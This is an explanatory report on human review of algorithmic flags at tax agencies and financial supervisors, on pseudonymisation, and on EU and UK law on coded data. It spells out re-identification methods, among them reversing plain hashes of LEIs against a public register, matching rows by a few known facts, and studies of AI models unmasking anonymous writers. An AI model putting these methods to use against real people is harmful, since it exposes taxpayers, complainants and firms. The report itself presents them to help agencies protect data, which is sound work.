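In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, officers were randomly shown one of two models' scores. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This is some reassurance that the scores did not sway officers much, but the experiment could not rule out an effect of about one point, which would be large given that only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. It also could not show whether officers caught errors, because there is no agreed right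 answer about whom a university should admit. The officers may have weighed the score carefully or barely looked at it.

Regulators have little reason to assume that giving reviewers an explanation with each flag, as is commonly suggested, will make them better at finding mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In 2025, the FCA ran an online experiment on whether explanations help consumers spot errors in AI-assisted credit decisions, and found that more information did not reliably help. Supervisors, unlike those consumers, know what a normal file looks like and can ask for more documents, so the FCA's result may not fully apply to them.

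### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, makes the best-known case against relying on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues from the evidence that people cannot be relied on to spot an algorithm's errors, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and sometimes add their own prejudice. Many policies let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees them, and these policies depend on that person spotting the errors.

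Green argues that the promise of oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable, so an agency can adopt one it should have rejected. When a wrong flag hurts someone, the promise also shifts blame, in Green's view, from the managers who bought the tool and the company that built it to the official who approved the flag, which is the position Robodebt's staff were in.

The EDPS warns that human oversight does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, argues that governments should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that case.

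The child-welfare studies show that Green's claim about human ability is too broad. Hotline staff in Allegheny noticed many wrong scores, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude, contrary to Green, that people should keep the power to override the machine because faults like Allegheny's will always occur.

The two sides partly make different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare review with full automation, under which every wrong flag would have led to an investigation, so catching 43% of them is clearly an improvement. Green worries that without the promise of review, an agency might not have used the tool at all, and there would have been no wrong flags. Allegheny's results don't remove that concern, since staff still investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged reports.

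The successful studies don't resolve the point about blame either, because even a very good reviewer has no say in which model the agency buys, what data it uses or how many flags arrive each morning. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should have a chance to review the decision. The successful studies support this proposal by showing that such evidence can be collected. They also show that reviewers' performance depends a lot on local conditions, so a tax agency can't treat Allegheny's result as proof that its own reviewers will do as well.

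### How to design a better review

Some agencies could ask reviewers to judge the case before they see the score. The Colorado teams heard the report before seeing the score, but the trial did not test whether this order mattered. Laboratory evidence is more direct. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), found that "cognitive forcing", which includes making people decide before they see the AI's advice, reduced overreliance. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so staff may resist them.

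The method does little when officials review only flagged cases, because they already know the model flagged each one. The agency would have to mix in some files that the model did not flag, which would take extra time but also turn up some false negatives.

An agency could measure officials' attention directly by adding invented files with flags that a careful official should dismiss. Airport security does something similar when software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. If officials dismissed 35 out of 50 of these flags, their true dismissal rate for flags of that kind would probably be between 56% and 81%. This test would be especially useful where a low override rate leaves it unclear whether officials are paying attention.

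There is little evidence that planting errors would also make reviewers better. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly saw an algorithm make the same mistake relied on it less. Too many planted errors could therefore lead officials to dismiss correct flags. The invented files also have to resemble real mistakes, and the agency needs to make sure none of them leads to a letter being sent to a real business.

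Many systems ask staff to give reasons only when they disagree with the machine. Allegheny's rule was similar, requiring approval only for a decision not to investigate a mandatory flag. This makes agreeing easier, especially late in the day. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend guidelines on when to override and a way for staff to justify overrides, but asking for reasons only when staff disagree may discourage the overrides an agency needs.

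Asking for reasons on both sides would remove that imbalance. The evidence for this rule is indirect, because the study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias but did not test the rule itself. Officials could also paste the same sentence into every file. That would be harder if they had to name a fact from the original records that supports the flag, such as a month in which card receipts exceeded declared sales.

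**Workload limits** also have a plausible basis. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance on automated advice. In Colorado, the score helped mainly in difficult cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. This suggests that human attention is most useful in hard cases, though it does not prove that longer discussions caused the benefit.

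An official who spends 15 minutes on each flag can review at most 32 in an eight-hour day. If the model raises 100 flags a day for that official, an agency that limits daily reviews has to hire more reviewers, leave some flags waiting, or raise the threshold for flagging and accept more false negatives. Without a limit, the agency can avoid that choice by letting the official spend less than five minutes on each flag.

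A **second independent reader** can help catch more wrong flags, but the result depends on the rule for disagreements. Suppose two officials are each as good as those in the restaurant example and make their mistakes independently. If either can dismiss a flag alone, they will catch 66% of wrong flags instead of 42%, but keep only 74% of right ones instead of 86%. If both must agree to dismiss a flag, they will keep 98% of right ones but catch only 17% of wrong ones.

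The second reader would probably help less than this, because the same confusing file can mislead both officials. Discussion is a different remedy, since colleagues who talk before deciding do not judge independently. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams reduced some disparities more, but team size was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the teams may explain the result. It may make sense for a regulator with few staff to reserve the second reader for flags that could lead to serious action, and to send disagreements to a third person.

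Training might also help, but the evidence is thin. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, but they may differ from the public in many ways besides training. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington hiring experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test meant to reveal their unconscious prejudices. Neither result shows that a training course would help a tax official notice that a flag is wrong. An agency could test this by planting the same wrong flags before and after the course.

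## How does pseudonymisation work, and how is it undone?

Replacing a name with a code can hide the name very well if the agency makes the code with a secret key and stores the key separately from the data. But the rest of the record stays visible. Someone who knows a few facts about a person or firm can often find the right row without the key, and the details that identify the person or firm are mostly the ones a supervisor needs.

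### Making the codes

The simplest method is a lookup table. The agency gives each taxpayer a random code and keeps a table that matches codes to names. Because the codes are random, nobody can work out a name from the code alone, whereas numbers that count upwards can reveal the order of the original list. The table grows with every new taxpayer, and a thief who copies it can identify everyone in it.

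With hashing, the agency calculates the code instead. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly run the function backwards. Anna Berg's tax number therefore gets the same code in every file, but anyone else who has the number can calculate that code too.

A keyed hash fixes this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. A random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. In *Pseudonymisation techniques and best practices* (2019), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, considers plain hashing weak and keyed hashing robust as long as the key stays secret. Encryption is similarly strong, and the key holder can turn an encrypted code back into the tax number directly. To reverse a keyed hash, the key holder has to keep a table matching codes to tax numbers or recalculate the codes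 until one matches.

The agency can also use a different key for each project. Berg might be K7-2093 in a study of restaurants and M4-8816 in a study of payroll taxes. An analyst who sees both files can't tell from the codes that the two rows belong to the same person.

| Method | What can someone do with the coded files and a list of tax numbers? | What must the agency guard? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with random codes | Follow a code from file to file | The table |
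| Plain hash | Put a name to every code | No secret protects the codes |
| Keyed hash, one key | Follow a code from file to file | The key |
| Keyed hash, one key per project | Follow a code only within a project | All the keys |

European privacy regulators published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. The regulators accept lookup tables, keyed codes and encryption as methods, according to Mondaq's *EDPB release pseudonymization guidelines to enhance GDPR compliance*.

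### Why plain hashing fails

Many firms that trade in financial markets need a legal entity identifier (LEI), a code of 20 letters and digits. Suppose a supervisor hashes each firm's LEI before sharing trading data with a research team. This looks safe because no computer could hash every possible LEI. The last two characters are check digits calculated from the other 18, which leaves about 10^28 combinations.

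The researchers don't need to try them all, because a public register lists the LEIs that firms actually hold, next to the firms' names. They can undo the codes in three steps:

1. Download the register.
2. Hash every LEI in it with the function the supervisor used. Only a few are in common use, so they can try each one.
3. Look up the supervisor's codes in the resulting list and read off the names.

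A laptop can do this in seconds. Even if the supervisor chose a deliberately slow hash function that took a tenth of a second per LEI, a list of three million would take only about three and a half days. The researchers could then reuse the hashed list for every later file the supervisor hashed in the same way.

Berg's tax number is even easier to recover and doesn't require a register. It has seven digits, so there are only ten million possibilities to try. Phone numbers and dates of birth have the same weakness. A keyed hash prevents the attack at step 2, because the researchers can't calculate the codes without the key.

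An analyst can still get round a keyed hash without seeing the key if the unit that holds it will return the code for any tax number the analyst sends. The analyst could send Berg's number, receive K7-2093 and look up her row. The unit should therefore control requests to make codes as strictly as requests to reverse them.

### Who holds the key, and what a log can prove

If the analysts hold the key, the codes protect taxpayers only from outsiders. Giving the key to a separate unit in the same agency is better, but a senior official may be able to overrule that unit. If the software supplier creates the codes, the agency has to trust the supplier with every name. *Pseudonymisation techniques and best practices* also describes an independent third party that makes the codes, and a variation in which several bodies must cooperate to make or reverse one.

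An independent key holder offers the strongest protection against misuse by the agency. For example, a national statistics office could hold the key and release a name only when the agency shows that the model has flagged the record. This arrangement slows every case and requires staff at both bodies. For a tax agency with thousands of routine flags, it may be more realistic for a separate internal unit to hold the key, with outside approval required for bulk requests.

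Whoever holds the key should encrypt it, store it apart from the data and log every request to use it. In the restaurant example, the model raised 60 flags, so if the log shows 63 restored names, an auditor can ask about the other three. There may be a good reason, since an agency sometimes has to restore a name to answer a person's request for their data or warn them of a data breach.

If an official can't edit the log, it can prove that they restored a particular name at a particular time. But an official could also identify someone without the log recording it, either by using a copy of the key on another computer or by recognising data such as Berg's sales figures. The log also doesn't show what an official did with a name afterwards.

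### Matching a record without the key

Someone who knows a few facts about Berg's restaurant can search the coded file for a row that matches those facts. For example, one of her former waiters who now works for the agency's software supplier might know the restaurant's district, the year it opened, the kind of food it serves and the day of the week it closes. If the file contains these details and only one row matches, he can read her sales, card receipts and risk score.

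A few ordinary facts are enough to single out a restaurant because the number of possible combinations multiplies. If a country's 60,000 restaurants were spread evenly over 200 districts, 30 opening years, 20 kinds of food and seven closing days, there would be 840,000 possible combinations. With *N* restaurants and *M* combinations, the share of restaurants whose combination is unique is about e^(−*N*/*M*), which is about 93% in this example.

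| Facts known | Possible combinations | Restaurants with a unique combination |
|---|---|---|
| District and opening year | 6,000 | Less than 0.01% |
| Also the kind of food | 120,000 | 61% |
| Also the closing day | 840,000 | 93% |

Real restaurants cluster in popular districts and cuisines, so fewer would be unique. But a tax file holds many more columns than these, including exact sums. The EDPB warns that re-identification is more likely to succeed when data consist of detailed individual records with many attributes.

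Researchers have shown this repeatedly with real data, and Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount the best-known results in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Narayanan and Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb using a handful of films. De Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records.

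In 2015, de Montjoye and others studied card payments, which are closer to the work of a tax agency or financial supervisor. The records had no names, but the shop and day of a few purchases were enough to single out most customers. Knowing roughly how much a customer had paid made this even easier.

One objection to such studies is that a file often covers only part of the population. If Berg isn't in the file, the only row that fits her may describe someone else's similar restaurant. In 2019 Rocher and others built a statistical model to estimate how often a match would be correct, even in an incomplete file. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify nearly every American.

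An attacker can name the person behind a unique row only if they have the same facts about that person from somewhere else, so these results don't mean that a stranger can name everyone in a coded file. People who already know the person, such as a colleague, a competitor or a former spouse, are the most likely to have those facts.

### When the text gives the writer away

Codes work well for data in fixed fields, such as the roughly seven billion transaction reports the FCA receives each year. They work badly for free text, such as the written accounts in reports of suspicious trades and orders. The FCA received just under 4,000 of those reports last year, one of its directors told the Treasury Committee in March. Replacing the names in a written account leaves in the events it describes, and AI language models have made it much easier to trace those events to a person.

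Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real identities on LinkedIn. The researchers summarised what each user had written, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4. The researchers point out that a human investigator could have used the same clues but would have needed hours.

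The forum users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. A second test used interviews with scientists about their work. The publisher had already redacted parts of the transcripts to protect the scientists. The agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists, got two wrong and gave no name for the rest. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand. This test is closer to the situation of a regulator that removes names from a complaint and assumes it is safe to share.

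More text makes re-identification easier. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), AI agents inferred more personal attributes as they saw more of a user's activity, which raised the risk of identification. A complainant who exchanges ten emails with a regulator therefore reveals more than one who fills in a form.

Some models can also recognise a writer without searching for anything. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, April 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, named Piper as the author of her unpublished drafts. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), another journalist got the same result with an extract from his 2019 book, though this was a weaker test because the model might have seen the book. The model could not identify people who had published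 nothing under their own names.

In December, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models one text at a time, without web access, and asked who wrote it. Their main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviewers' identities had never been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

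The result depended on how familiar the writer was to the model. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. Most people who complain about a bank have published little, so a model is unlikely to recognise their style. An academic, journalist or frequent forum user who complains has less protection. In tests on public texts, the model was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more, so someone trying to unmask complainants could ignore guesses below that level.

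Most complainants are at greater risk from what they describe. A redacted report might still refer to "the finance director of a housebuilder who sold shares two days before a profit warning". Profit warnings are public, and listed companies disclose their directors' share sales, so a reader could find the name in minutes. A firm that sees a redacted complaint about itself can also compare it with its own list of customers or employees. The conference experiment suggests that such a list helps a lot, although Desai and colleagues did not test complaints.

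Rewriting a text only partly hides who wrote it. Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase texts to disguise the author's style. On private reviews contributed by the researchers and two students, two other models' accuracy at identifying the author fell from about 41% to about 15%. Papers and stories kept more identifying detail, and their authors were almost as easy to identify as before.

A regulator could instead extract a few fixed fields from each complaint, such as the product, the month and the type of problem, and let analysts see only those. It would store the original text alongside the names, under the same controls. The fields would be enough to count complaints about each firm, but they might leave out unusual details that show an investigator how a fraud works.

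### Why firms are harder to hide

Firms are fewer than people, differ enormously in size and often have to publish their accounts. In an invented country with five banks, anyone can look up these figures:

| Bank | Total assets in published accounts |
|---|---|
| Northbank | €412.3 billion |
| Harbour Savings | €267.9 billion |
| Central Mutual | €96.8 billion |
| Eastern Credit | €41.2 billion |
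| Valley Bank | €38.6 billion |

The supervisor gives a research team a coded file. One row reads "Q3-118, total assets €267.9 billion, liquid assets sufficient for 19 days of heavy withdrawals". The total assets figure immediately identifies the institution as Harbour Savings. The liquidity figure is confidential, and customers might rush to withdraw their money if they learned it.

Rounding does little to hide the identity of the large banks. To the nearest €10 billion, Eastern Credit and Valley Bank both have assets of €40 billion, but Harbour Savings is still the only bank with €270 billion. Even to the nearest €100 billion, the three largest banks have different figures (€400 billion, €300 billion and €100 billion). The two largest share a figure only when the supervisor rounds to the nearest €500 billion, which also rounds the other three banks' assets to zero.

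Removing total assets from the file wouldn't be enough to hide the banks' identities, because banks also publish their lending, profits and capital ratios. Their behaviour can identify them too. In a file of payments between banks, the code that appears most often probably belongs to one of the largest, and a code that disappears in the month of a merger probably belongs to the bank that was taken over. Competitors and traders have the skill to identify banks in these ways, and could profit from doing so.

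Statistical offices have long faced this problem when they publish totals. Suppose five banks have overdue loans to shipping companies of €70 million, €20 million, €5 million, €3 million and €2 million. The second bank can subtract its own €20 million from the published total of €100 million and conclude that the first has at most €80 million, which is only 14% above the true figure.

Offices use dominance rules to catch such cases. One version withholds a total if the largest *n* firms contribute more than *k* per cent of it. With *n* = 2 and *k* = 85, the office would withhold the shipping total because two banks account for 90%. A related rule, known as the *p*% rule, tests how closely the second-largest firm could estimate the largest. If *T* is the total, *x*₁ the largest contribution and *x*₂ the second-largest, the office withholds the total when:

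*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

Here the left side is €10 million. If *p* is 15, the right side is €10.5 million, so the office withholds the total. It may also have to withhold a second figure, because readers could otherwise find the shipping figure by subtracting the amounts for every other industry from the banks' total overdue loans.

A supervisor can use these rules to decide which industry totals are safe to publish, but the rules can't make its working data safe. A row about one bank fails any dominance rule because that bank contributes 100% of the row's values.

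### Linking records makes matching easier

The agency found the problem in Berg's accounts by comparing her tax return with her card receipts, so both files had to use the same code for her. The shared code also helps an attacker. An employee of the payment company who knows her card receipts can use them to find K7-2093. In a joined file, the employee can then see her tax return and everything else the agency has linked to that code.

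Each new source also adds columns, which makes more rows unique. ENISA's guidance describes the most protective option, giving a person a new code every time they appear, but notes that this prevents any comparison between databases. A supervisor that links people and firms, as the FCA does to find fraud networks, could not use this option.

Changing the codes every year would limit the damage from a single match, but the agency could no longer see that the same restaurant had under-declared three years in a row. It would also struggle to feed audit results back into the model, since the code may have changed by the time an audit ends.

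A better compromise is for the unit with the key to join the files and then give analysts only what they need. Berg's card receipts of €240,150, for example, are about 1.3 times her declared sales of €182,400. If the model works almost as well with this ratio, the analysts don't need the sums. Leaving them out makes Berg harder to identify, because thousands of restaurants might share the rounded ratio but hardly any would share both exact sums. The unit can also replace the stable code with a new one for this project before handing over the file.

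This takes some planning, because the agency has to know which details matter before analysts have explored the data. It may need to let a small team see the full records first, then remove columns once the model is ready.

### Stronger techniques and their cost

Some techniques change the data themselves, so that matching fails even when an attacker knows a lot. One is *k*-anonymity, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining k-anonymity*, defines as requiring every record to share its combination of indirectly identifying attributes with at least *k* − 1 others. If *k* is 5, anyone looking for Berg should find at least five rows that could be hers.

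To achieve this, the agency makes the data coarser. It might replace her district with the whole city, her declared sales with "€150,000–200,000" and her card receipts with "€200,000–250,000". But then a restaurant with sales of €199,000 and card receipts of €201,000 looks identical to one with €151,000 and €249,000. The gap between sales and receipts is €2,000 for the first, which hardly matters, and €98,000 for the second.

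A restaurant whose card receipts are five times its declared sales may have no similar records to group it with. The agency would have to remove it or make the groups so wide that it no longer looks unusual, so the most suspicious records are among the first to be lost or obscured. *k*-anonymity can also fail to protect private information. If auditors caught all five restaurants in Berg's group under-declaring, a reader learns that Berg under-declared without knowing which row is hers.

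Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. The agency adds random noise to its answers, and a number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results *S*, the procedure *M* must satisfy:

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*)

A small ε means strong privacy, because the results would be almost equally likely whatever that person's record contained. Adding noise works well for counts. If an agency asks how many of 1,000 restaurants have under-declared, changing one record changes the answer by at most one. At an ε of 0.5, the noise is typically about two, so a true count of 50 might come out as 48 or 53.

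Differential privacy works very badly for flags, because a flag is supposed to depend on one restaurant's record. At an ε of 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. If the agency wants to flag 90% of under-declarers, it can miss only 10% of them. An honest restaurant can then escape a flag at most 1.65 times as often as an under-declarer, or 16.5% of the time, so the agency would have to flag at least 83.5% of honest restaurants.

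Among 1,000 restaurants with 50 under-declarers, that means 45 correct flags and about 793 wrong ones. Precision would be about 5%, barely better than choosing restaurants at random. With an ε of 3, the agency could raise precision to about 51% at best, but few people would call the privacy strong, since the contents of one owner's record could make a result up to 20 times as likely.

With synthetic data, the agency doesn't have to release real records. It can use artificial restaurants to test software or let suppliers demonstrate their products, but not to choose whom to audit, because they don't correspond to real restaurants.

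Outliers are also a problem for synthetic data. If the program that generates the data smooths out rare cases, suppliers can't show that their tools would find them, but if it copies them closely, it may reveal the real ones. For example, a synthetic banking sector that included a bank with assets of €267.9 billion would still point to Harbour Savings.

| Technique | What happens to Berg's record | What it is good for | Can it tell the agency to audit her? |
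|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Stays exact, under a code | Scoring and linking individual cases | Yes |
| *k*-anonymity | Blends into a group | Sharing less detailed records | Only her group |
| Differential privacy | Has little effect on any result | Publishing counts and averages; training models | Not with useful precision |
| Synthetic data | Gives way to artificial records | Testing software | No |

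An agency can use different techniques at different stages. It could let suppliers compete on synthetic data, then train the chosen model on real records with differential privacy, so that someone who obtained the model could learn little about any one taxpayer in the training data. The noise that differential privacy adds would probably make the model worse at recognising rare kinds of fraud. The agency could measure this loss before deciding how much noise to add. It would then score restaurants by running the model on their exact figures, with project-specific codes identifying each restaurant.

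## What legal protection do pseudonymised data carry?

When an authority replaces names with codes but can still use the key, the GDPR covers the coded file much as it covered the original. Data protection law may not apply to a recipient who cannot identify anyone, as the CJEU ruled in 2025 in a dispute over a failed bank. The GDPR mostly does not cover data about companies, named or not, so their protection depends on supervisors' duty of secrecy.

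### What the law means by pseudonymised and anonymous

Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information. The organisation must keep that information separately and take technical and organisational measures to prevent the data from being linked to a person. A tax agency that replaces names with codes but keeps the key in the same folder as the data has not pseudonymised the data in the legal sense.

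The GDPR describes anonymous information only in its preamble. Under recital 26, information is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organisation must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation explain how to apply this test. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In one of the draft's examples, an advertising company that uses codes to track people across websites can identify them even though it never learns who they are. On that reasoning, a model that picks out K7-2093 for an audit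 has already identified Anna Berg.

Several points in the draft make it hard for a regulator to call coded data anonymous:

- An organisation that could hire a specialist to re-identify people has the means to do so.
- Lack of motive is a weak argument, because motives are hard to prove and can change.
- If the law lets an organisation obtain the missing information, it has the means to identify people.
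- A legal ban can make re-identification unlikely, unless there is evidence that people would ignore it. A promise in a contract does not count as a legal ban, though it can support technical measures.

If a supervisor can order a bank to hand over its customers' names, the supervisor can't treat the bank's coded payment records as anonymous just because the bank kept the key.

### The Banco Popular comments

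Under Recital 26, pseudonymised data should count as information on an identifiable person if someone could attribute them to that person using additional information. Read literally, this makes pseudonymised data personal for everyone who holds them, as long as the additional information exists anywhere. That reading was at issue in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks in the euro area. On 7 June 2017 it put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution, a procedure for handling a bank's failure outside ordinary insolvency. Shareholders and some creditors lost their investments, and Santander bought the bank for one euro. EU law entitles such investors to compensation if they would have done better in ordinary insolvency. The SRB hired the consultancy Deloitte to assess whether they would have, and made a preliminary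 decision on compensation. It had not consulted the investors before that decision, so it invited their comments afterwards, as SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) explains.

Investors had to register and prove their identity before commenting. The SRB replaced their names with random codes and sent Deloitte the comments on its valuation. According to datenschutz-notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, only the SRB could link the codes back to people. The SRB's privacy notice did not mention Deloitte, and some investors complained to the EDPS. The EDPS found that the SRB had failed in its duty to tell people who would receive their data. This duty comes from a separate regulation for EU bodies, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

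The SRB challenged the finding and won in the General Court, the EU's lower court, in April 2023. The judges held that the EDPS had wrongly assumed that the comments related to their authors, without examining their content or how the SRB would use them. They also held that the EDPS should have asked whether Deloitte could identify the authors. The EDPS appealed. The EDPB intervened to support the EDPS, and the European Commission to support the SRB, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025).

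The CJEU overturned that judgment on 4 September 2025. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS did not need to analyse the comments further. However, it rejected the EDPS's broad reading of recital 26 on identification. Coding can prevent people other than the controller from identifying anyone, in which case the data may not be personal for them. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach because the status of the data depends on who holds them.

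The duty to inform people applies when the controller collects their data, and the SRB knew then who the investors were. The Court therefore assessed the duty from the SRB's viewpoint, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone. If the recipient's viewpoint decided the matter, the controller would have to work out what a recipient might be able to do with people's data before it could tell them about that recipient.

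The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court to decide the SRB's remaining argument, that the EDPS had breached its right to good administration. The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet. Its ruling could still affect the EDPS's decision, but the General Court has to follow the CJEU's interpretation of personal data.

The CJEU also left open whether the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. Investors wrote them in their own words, and the studies of interviews and reviews showed that removing a name from free text may not hide its author for long.

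### The same file in different hands

Suppose the tax agency gives its coded restaurant file to several organisations. The table shows how the ruling and the EDPB's draft apply to each.

| Who holds the coded file | Are the data personal for them? |
|---|---|
| The tax agency, which has the key | Yes |
| The agency's analysts, who cannot see the key | Yes, because they work for the agency |
| A software supplier acting on the agency's instructions | Yes |
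| An independent research institute that cannot identify anyone | No |
| An independent institute that could recognise owners from their sales figures | Yes |
| Another authority with the power to demand the names | Yes |

According to the EDPB's draft, a supplier that works on a controller's behalf (a processor) must assess whether data are personal from the controller's perspective. Otherwise, a controller could escape the law by outsourcing the work. On this reasoning, even if the FCA had replaced the names with codes in the Palantir trial, the records would still have been personal data in Palantir's hands, because Palantir was a processor.

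The draft treats an independent recipient differently. In its example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to a research institute. The excerpts don't identify anyone by themselves, the institute decides how to use them, and they never return to the hospital. Whether they are personal data therefore depends on whether the institute could identify the patients.

Passing on a pseudonymised file can bring an institute under the GDPR. If the institute is reasonably likely to send the restaurant file to a payment company that could recognise Berg's card receipts, the data become personal for the payment company and, indirectly, for the institute. The agency should therefore control onward sharing before it assumes that the GDPR does not apply to the institute.

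The restaurant file would probably still fail the test because it contains exact sums. The relative approach is most useful when the agency also removes these sums or makes them less precise. If the agency relies on codes alone, a recipient would have to show that it had no realistic way of obtaining a list of sales or card receipts to match against the file.

### Guidelines that the ruling overtook

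The EDPB adopted its draft Guidelines 01/2025 on pseudonymisation in January 2025, eight months before the judgment, and took comments until the end of February. In *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025), Hunton expected a final version later that year. In December, ΕΑΕΕ (2025), the Greek insurers' association, told its members to expect it in 2026. The EDPB does not appear to have published it yet.

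A central idea in the draft is the "pseudonymisation domain", the group of people and systems that the controller wants to prevent from linking records to individuals. The domain can be a single team. A tax agency could define it as the analysts and the software supplier, then check whether any of them could get the key or recognise a restaurant from its details. A narrow domain is easier to secure, but securing it does not ensure that people outside it, such as someone who steals the file, cannot link records to individuals. Hunton notes that the draft leaves open how organisations should assess in practice whether their pseudonymisation works.

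The part of the EDPB's older draft that most needs revision is its treatment of recipients. According to Mondaq, the draft treated pseudonymised data as personal even if the holder had no access to the additional information. The CJEU rejected that position as a general rule. The EDPB's newer draft on anonymisation follows the judgment, so it is the better starting point for an authority that wants to know what its research partners must do. The older draft is still useful on how to separate keys from data and decide who should be unable to link the data to individuals.

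### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding its own version of the ruling to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, which would also reword Article 22. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if another organisation could. It would also not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

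The Commission's rule on later recipients goes further than the Court did. Under existing case law, handing data to someone who can identify people may make the data personal for the sender too. The Commission's text would make it easier for a company to hold detailed coded records outside the GDPR and sell them to a buyer who has the names.

The EDPB and the EDPS criticised the new definition in a joint opinion (Kaufmann, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*). Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White. The member states had removed the definition from their own draft by 20 February 2026, IAPP reported in *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026).

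In *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, accepts that the Commission's approach could relieve companies of some duties. But it says the status of data would then depend on each organisation's capabilities and internal arrangements, which would make the law harder to enforce. It also points out that nobody had carried out an impact assessment.

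That objection also applies in part to the Court's ruling, which already makes the status of data depend on who holds it. The member states' alternative accepts this but would address it in a new Article 29a, among the GDPR's rules on controllers' duties, and leave the definition of personal data unchanged. The article would state that pseudonymisation may effectively prevent people other than the controller from identifying someone. The June text would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on how to apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation. The opinion would not directly bind controllers or national regulators, although the EDPB could later make a binding decision in a particular case.

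The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, keeping the existing definition of personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). The Commission's wording is therefore unlikely to be adopted, though the campaign group noyb counts more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy tabled by members of Parliament (*Ranking*, 2026).

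Critics disagree about whether the compromise is an improvement. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomes the removal of the worst proposals but still sees risks to fundamental rights. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the member states deleted most of the main reforms and left the rest to authorities that have always read the GDPR broadly.

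The outcome makes little difference to a tax agency's own files, because the agency holds the key and the data would therefore be personal for it under any of these texts. The outcome matters more to research partners and other independent recipients, who could find it easier or harder to show that the GDPR does not apply to them.

### Britain makes re-identification a crime

British law uses much the same definitions, and the ICO's guidance accepts that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. To test whether data are anonymous, the ICO suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and can use the internet, public records and ordinary enquiries, but has no specialist skills and does not resort to crime. Such a person can now do a great deal to identify someone by using AI agents, which can search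 the web for a few dollars.

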